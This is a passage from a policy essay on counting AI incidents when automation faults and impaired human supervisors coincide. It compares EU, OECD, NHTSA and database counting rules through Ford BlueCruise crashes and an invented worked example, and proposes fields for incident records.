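The EU's AI Act requires a causal link, defining a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious harm to health or certain other harms. Providers of high-risk AI systems must report such incidents to national authorities, within 10 days if someone has died.

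The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets this link as a but-for test, which is met if the harm probably would not have happened without the failure. The failure can lead to the harm through what a person does or fails to do. In one of the draft's examples, an AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify.

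The draft covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". Any provider should expect a tired doctor to accept some wrong results. It is less clear whether a drunk doctor's error is unexpected, and the provider makes the first judgement when it decides whether to report.

The but-for test also has its usual problem with chains of failures. Suppose software that monitors a gas network fails to raise an alarm, and an explosion kills someone while the only operator who could have responded is drunk. As with the silent alarm and the drunk nurse, the software's failure was not a but-for cause, because the operator would not have responded to an alarm anyway. Read literally, the draft would not require a report, and the authorities might not learn about the defect until the alarm failed again with a sober operator on duty. This is a serious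 weakness because the rule's first stated objective is early warning.

Two large groups of products are mostly outside this duty. The AI Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle-approval rules, so a crash like the one in Philadelphia would not be reportable under the Act if it happened in Europe. Under the Act, providers of AI in medical devices have to report only infringements of fundamental rights, because medical-device law has its own reporting system. In that system, an incident can include "use-error due to ergonomic features", so a user's mistake can count as an incident if the device's design helped cause it. Ford's driver monitor raises much the same issue of whether the design contributed to the user's mistake.

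The EU's duty to report incidents will probably have little practical effect until its rules for high-risk AI systems apply. The reporting article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But the EU has since postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives these dates and still lists the incident guidance as a draft.

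The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, defines incidents more broadly. Its *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) includes any event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Because "use" is enough, the system does not have to malfunction. If hands-free driving encouraged the Philadelphia driver to look at her phone, the crash would be an AI incident even if the car worked as Ford intended. An event that could have caused harm but did not is an "AI hazard".

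### Databases built from public reports

The AI Incident Database collects incidents mainly from news stories that volunteers and editors submit. Its editors define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated". An allegation is enough, so the database can record events long before a court or safety agency has decided anything. But it usually misses events that no journalist covers. Journalists report fatal crashes in hands-free mode but seldom report that a tired clerk approved a wrong automated decision.

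Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) developed a stricter scheme for classifying these incidents. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) requires that someone or something was harmed and that the harm can be "directly linked" to the behavior of an AI system. Classifiers consider whether the harm might have been avoided if the technology had acted differently. This resembles the but-for test, but the scheme does not specify what the system's behavior should be compared with. The two men in Philadelphia might have lived if the Ford had braked, so the crash would probably qualify, even though another good car from 2022 might not have braked either.

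Slattery and colleagues (2024) built the MIT AI Risk Repository from risks described in earlier publications, and labeled the cause of each as a human, an AI system, or other or unclear. In the first version, they attributed 51 percent of the risks to AI and 34 percent to humans. These are shares of the risks described in publications, so they do not measure how often AI or people cause real harm.

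The AI Incident Database uses the same field to record which entity is "presented as the main cause" of an incident, and it lists AI as the cause of the Amazon outage there. Because the field allows only one choice, it cannot record a shared failure. Someone classifying the Philadelphia case has to choose the driver or the car, or else choose "other" and lose the information that both were involved. Separate fields for human and AI failures would solve this problem.

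| Counting rule | Link required between the AI and the harm | Would a crash like Philadelphia count? |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's order | System engaged within 30 seconds of the crash | Yes |
| EU AI Act, with the draft guidance | AI failure was a but-for cause, without unexpected user error | No, because cars are outside the duty |
| OECD | Use or malfunction directly or indirectly led to harm | Probably |
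| AI Incident Database | Somebody alleges harm and an AI system is implicated | Yes, if somebody submits it |
| CSET | Harm directly linked to the AI's behavior | Probably |
| MIT cause field | None; it names one main cause | As "human", "AI" or "other" |

### The same deaths in two totals

NHTSA also counts *alcohol-impaired-driving deaths*, meaning all deaths in crashes where at least one driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.08 g/dL or more. It counted 12,429 such deaths for 2023. Like the Level 2 order, this rule does not depend on cause, and NHTSA warns in its publications that the term does not mean that alcohol caused the crash.

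The Philadelphia crash belongs in the Level 2 file because BlueCruise was on. Its two deaths also belong in the alcohol total if the driver's blood alcohol level was at least 0.08, as the NTSB's estimate of 0.14 to 0.19 implies. The San Antonio death meets both rules too, although the driver who had been drinking was in the stationary Honda. Each total can be correct, but adding them together would count all three deaths twice.

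Even the count of alcohol-impaired deaths depends on which test result a clerk enters. Besides the hospital's serum test, a laboratory tested a blood sample that police had obtained from the Philadelphia driver under a warrant. The result was 0.078, just below the threshold, and the NTSB could not find out when the sample was taken. If a clerk entered that figure without adjusting for the time between the crash and the sample, the two deaths would not count as alcohol-impaired. They would still count as *alcohol-involved*, which requires only that a driver had some alcohol in their blood.

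*Alcohol-attributable* deaths are those that would not have occurred without the alcohol. Their number must be estimated, not just counted, because it depends on how many of the same crashes sober drivers would have had. The relative risks from the two roadside studies imply that about 25 to 37 of every 100 crashes by drivers at 0.08 would have happened anyway, but only 5 to 8 of every 100 at 0.15. An attributable total would exclude those crashes and include some by drivers below 0.08, since smaller amounts of alcohol can also cause crashes.

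Agencies sometimes count deaths that involved a factor as deaths caused by it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has estimated road deaths attributable to drinking from the proportion of deaths in which a driver had a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08% or higher, which measures involvement. The approximation is fairly good for very drunk drivers, who would seldom have crashed sober. It would be poor for automation, because a Level 2 system can be on for hours at a time and many of the crashes during those hours would have happened without it.

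### The old claim that human error causes 94 percent of crashes

For years, companies and officials promoted self-driving cars by saying that human error causes 94 percent of crashes. The number comes from a survey in which NHTSA investigators examined 5,470 American crashes between 2005 and 2007 and assigned one *critical reason* to each. In a 2015 summary for the agency, after weighting the sample to represent the country, Santokh Singh reported that the critical reason was attributed to drivers in 94 percent of crashes, to vehicles in 2 percent and to the environment in 2 percent. The critical reason was unknown in the rest.

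A critical reason is the immediate reason for the event that made the crash likely, and is often the last failure in a chain. Singh wrote that it was "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" and that it did not assign fault, but people read it as both the cause and an assignment of fault. They also inferred that removing the driver would prevent 94 percent of crashes. That does not follow even if every driver made a mistake, because a computer could make some of the same mistakes or new ones.

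In 2020, IIHS researchers used the same survey to estimate that self-driving cars would prevent only about a third of crashes if their sole advantages were perceiving hazards better than people and never becoming incapacitated. Designers would have to put safety ahead of speed and convenience to prevent most of the others, which involved choices such as driving too fast for the conditions. In January 2022, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy publicly urged the Department of Transportation to stop using the 94 percent figure.

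The method is especially misleading for a supervised system. A Level 2 driver's job is to catch what the car misses, so when both fail, the driver's failure will usually come last. An investigator choosing a single critical reason for the Philadelphia crash would almost certainly have chosen something about the driver. The limits of the car's sensors and the weakness of its monitor would not have affected the percentage. The survey would not have included this crash, however, because it covered only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight.

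### One hundred incidents, five totals

An invented example shows how much the rules' results can differ. A database holds 100 serious crashes, all with automation engaged. In 20 of them, the system was faulty and the supervisor was impaired. In 15 only the system was faulty, in 40 only the supervisor was impaired, and in 25 there was neither failure. To estimate what would have happened otherwise, we can use the earlier invented rates per 100,000 hazards: 2 crashes with neither failure, 6 with only a system fault, 10 with only an impaired supervisor, and 50 with both.

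A rule based on engagement counts all 100 crashes as AI incidents, while a rule based on the presence of a fault counts 35 (20 + 15).

A count by *necessity* includes only the crashes that a working system would have prevented. When both failures were present, a working system would have cut the rate from 50 to 10, preventing 80 percent of the 20 crashes, or 16. When only the system was faulty, a working one would have cut the rate from 6 to 2, preventing two-thirds of the 15 crashes, or 10. The total is 26.

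A count by responsibility share divides each crash that needed both failures between the supervisor and the system. The system's share is 44 percent, as calculated earlier, so the 20 such crashes add 8.8 to its count. The 10 crashes with only a system fault again count in full, which brings the total to 18.8.

Finally, a database might record the supervisor as the cause of every crash in which the supervisor was impaired. It would then attribute to the AI only the 15 crashes in which the supervisor was fit.

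| | Crashes | Engaged | Fault present | Necessity | Responsibility share | Impaired human recorded as the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both failures | 20 | 20 | 20 | 16 | 8.8 | 0 |
| System fault only | 15 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Impairment only | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI's total | 100 | 100 | 35 | 26 | 18.8 | 15 |

A newspaper could therefore report that AI was involved in all 100 crashes, while the manufacturer reported that its system was the recorded cause of only 15, and both would be correct. The count of 100 includes 65 crashes without any system fault. The count of 15 includes about 5 crashes that would have happened even with a working system, and leaves out about 16 that a working system would have prevented.

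The supervisors were impaired in 60 crashes. By the same calculation, fit supervisors would have prevented 17.6 of the 20 crashes with both failures and 32 of the 40 with impairment alone, or 49.6 in total. If all the impairment came from alcohol, 60 crashes would be alcohol-involved and 49.6 alcohol-attributable. The responsibility shares are 42.4 crashes for the supervisors, 18.8 for the system and 38.8 for background risk, which add up to 100.

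The necessity counts overlap, as attributable fractions do. The system's count of 26 and the supervisors' count of 49.6 add up to 75.6, but correcting both failures everywhere would prevent only 61.2 crashes.

All of these steps compare a faulty system with a working one rather than automation with ordinary driving, so even the total of 26 does not show whether the automation made the roads more dangerous. It also leaves out any part the system played in making supervisors inattentive.

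### Crashes that never reach the database

A database can apply its rule only to reported events. The NTSB found that Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 incidents to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2025, about 85 percent of the total. The next two companies reported 99 and 60, and 17 others reported 31 or fewer, nine of them fewer than 10.

Much of this gap comes from *telematics*, the equipment that lets a car send data to its manufacturer. Telematics was the source of 83 percent of Tesla's reports but, by the NTSB's figures, only about a quarter of other companies' reports. Those companies rely more on customer complaints, insurance claims and the news.

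Telematics may not explain the whole gap. Without those reports, Tesla would still have had about 415 reports, four times as many as the next company. Its cars may also cover far more miles with the system on, or crash more often per mile. Readers cannot determine the cause from the file because NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not adjust the counts for the number of cars or the distance they travel. The agency warns against assuming that the data are statistically representative.

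Other companies also make many cars that could have such crashes. In a study of 2023 models from nine carmakers, not including Tesla, 54 percent had the lane-centering equipment that a Level 2 system needs. The NTSB concluded that companies probably underreport Level 2 crashes.

The two Ford crashes show how this happens. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash almost two weeks later, when its staff saw a post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB contacted it. The Philadelphia car automatically called 911 after the impact and sent Ford some crash data, but the data did not show whether BlueCruise was on. Ford's other data programs were not designed to detect crashes. If nobody had posted on the forum and the NTSB had not investigated, both crashes might be missing from the federal file.

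The rules give companies little reason to find out more about crashes. A company must report a crash only once it has "notice" of it. In comments to NHTSA, Consumer Reports (2026) objected that manufacturers can avoid reporting by not collecting the data, and proposed that any company able to monitor its cars should have a duty to identify crashes. NHTSA kept the definition, pointing out that notice can come from any source, including news stories and lawsuits, and that the agency also looks at police reports and complaints. That addresses the worry that a company might ignore crashes it has heard about, but it does not require the company to look for others. A manufacturer that installs better crash detection still looks more dangerous than one that does not.

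Crashes with impaired drivers may be even harder to count. Without data from the car, an investigator may have to rely on the driver to say whether automation was on. A drunk driver may not remember, may leave it out for fear of having misused the system, or may claim it falsely to shift the blame. The Philadelphia driver told police that her car was in "auto drive" mode, and the car's data later confirmed this, but reading the data required Ford's support and a special tool.

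The number of reports is also growing quickly. NHTSA now expects about 3,700 initial Level 2 reports a year, while the NTSB counted fewer than 3,000 in the first four and a half years. More cars, better detection or more dangerous driving could each cause this rise, and the number of reports alone cannot distinguish between them.

### Choosing a rule for a purpose

#### Finding defects

To find defects, an agency needs a broad rule for counting crashes that people can apply quickly. Whether the system was engaged is a good test because a company can often check it within days, while finding the cause may take two years, as it did for the Ford crashes. The agency can then look for patterns, such as repeated collisions with stopped vehicles at night. It should keep crashes with impaired drivers in the count, since these may show what the system does when nobody corrects it.

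A broad rule also produces many irrelevant reports. In the invented example, an investigator would find a system fault in only 35 of the 100 crashes. This is acceptable if the reports are used to start investigations, but it is unfair for newspapers to treat each report as a failure of AI.

#### Comparing systems

Comparing two systems requires crash rates based on equally complete reporting. Suppose cars with system A have 100 serious crashes in 50 million miles, while cars with system B have 100 in 25 million. System B's rate is twice as high. But A's manufacturer detects 95 of its crashes through telematics, while B's manufacturer learns of only 20.

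| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 95 | 20 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 2 | 4 |

The more dangerous system looks much safer, even after we adjust for mileage. Adding mileage to NHTSA's file would therefore help only if companies detected crashes in the same way. The comparison would also have to account for differences in roads and drivers.

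#### Forecasting harm

Necessity is the right basis for predicting what a repair would achieve. In the example, repairing every faulty system would prevent 26 of the 100 crashes. A planner relying on the recorded cause would expect to prevent only 15, and might wrongly reject a repair that was worth its cost. The responsibility share of 18.8 is also too low, because it does not fully count the crashes that a working system would have prevented by itself.

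Predicting future totals also requires *exposure*, the number of miles or hazards under each combination of conditions. The invented crashes and rates imply about 1.94 million hazards, only 40,000 of which involved both a faulty system and an impaired supervisor. Those 2 percent of hazards produced 20 percent of the crashes. If more drunk people used faulty systems and these hazards doubled to 80,000, total crashes would rise from 100 to 120, and the number that working systems could have prevented would rise from 26 to 42. In a database that attributed every crash involving an impaired human to that human, the AI's total would stay at 15.

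Responsibility shares are useful for dividing a fixed sum, such as the costs an insurance fund has to recover from manufacturers and drivers. Recording the impaired human as the sole cause has no comparable use. An agency planning a campaign against drunk driving would learn more from the number of crashes in which alcohol was present, or the number the campaign could prevent.

### What to record

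A database does not have to choose one rule if it records the facts that each rule needs. For shared failures, the most important ones are these:

| Field | What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Impairment | The kind, any test result, when the sample was taken, and whether anyone tested | Separating involvement from causation |
| System state | Whether the system was available, on, refused or switched off, with times, and any faults | Separating engagement from failure |
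| Alerts | Each warning, when it came, and what the supervisor did next | Judging whether a fit supervisor could have responded |
| Exposure | Miles with the system on, by type of road and time of day | Calculating rates |
| Source | How the company learned of the crash | Estimating how many crashes are missing |

Incident forms must record "not tested" separately from "sober". Nobody tested the Uber operator in Tempe for alcohol or drugs, and a blank field would have looked the same as a negative result. Forms should also record the kind of impairment, because a single "driver impaired" box would count a stroke, a double shift and a night of drinking as the same thing.

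NHTSA's file has some of these fields, including the source of each report and whether the system was engaged. The agency's list of what the public files contain mentions road surfaces and police investigations but not the driver's sobriety. The written narrative of the crash could mention sobriety, but a company can ask NHTSA to keep parts of the narrative confidential as business information. Consumer Reports argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential.

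Level 2 reports are due within five days of notice, which can be before blood test results are available. Companies have to update a report when they receive important new information, but they don't have to look for it.

The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to record system availability, engagement, refused activations, driver alerts and faults. The cars would also have to notify the manufacturer automatically after a reportable crash. New cars in the EU already have to record the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. NHTSA had planned to propose adding automation data to the crash records required in the United States, but dropped the plan in 2025.

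In 2017, the NTSB also asked for reports of the miles cars travel with automation on. NHTSA declined in 2026 to add mileage to the order, saying that this would change the order's focus and increase the burden on companies. It can still request mileage in an individual investigation. The present order's burden is small. NHTSA estimates that about 110 companies together spend 19,208 hours a year on it, roughly the work of ten full-time employees. Manufacturers whose cars already send data on miles driven with the system on could report it cheaply, but the others might have to build new equipment into their cars.

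The necessity and responsibility-share counts depend on how many miles had a drunk driver, which even complete mileage data would not show.
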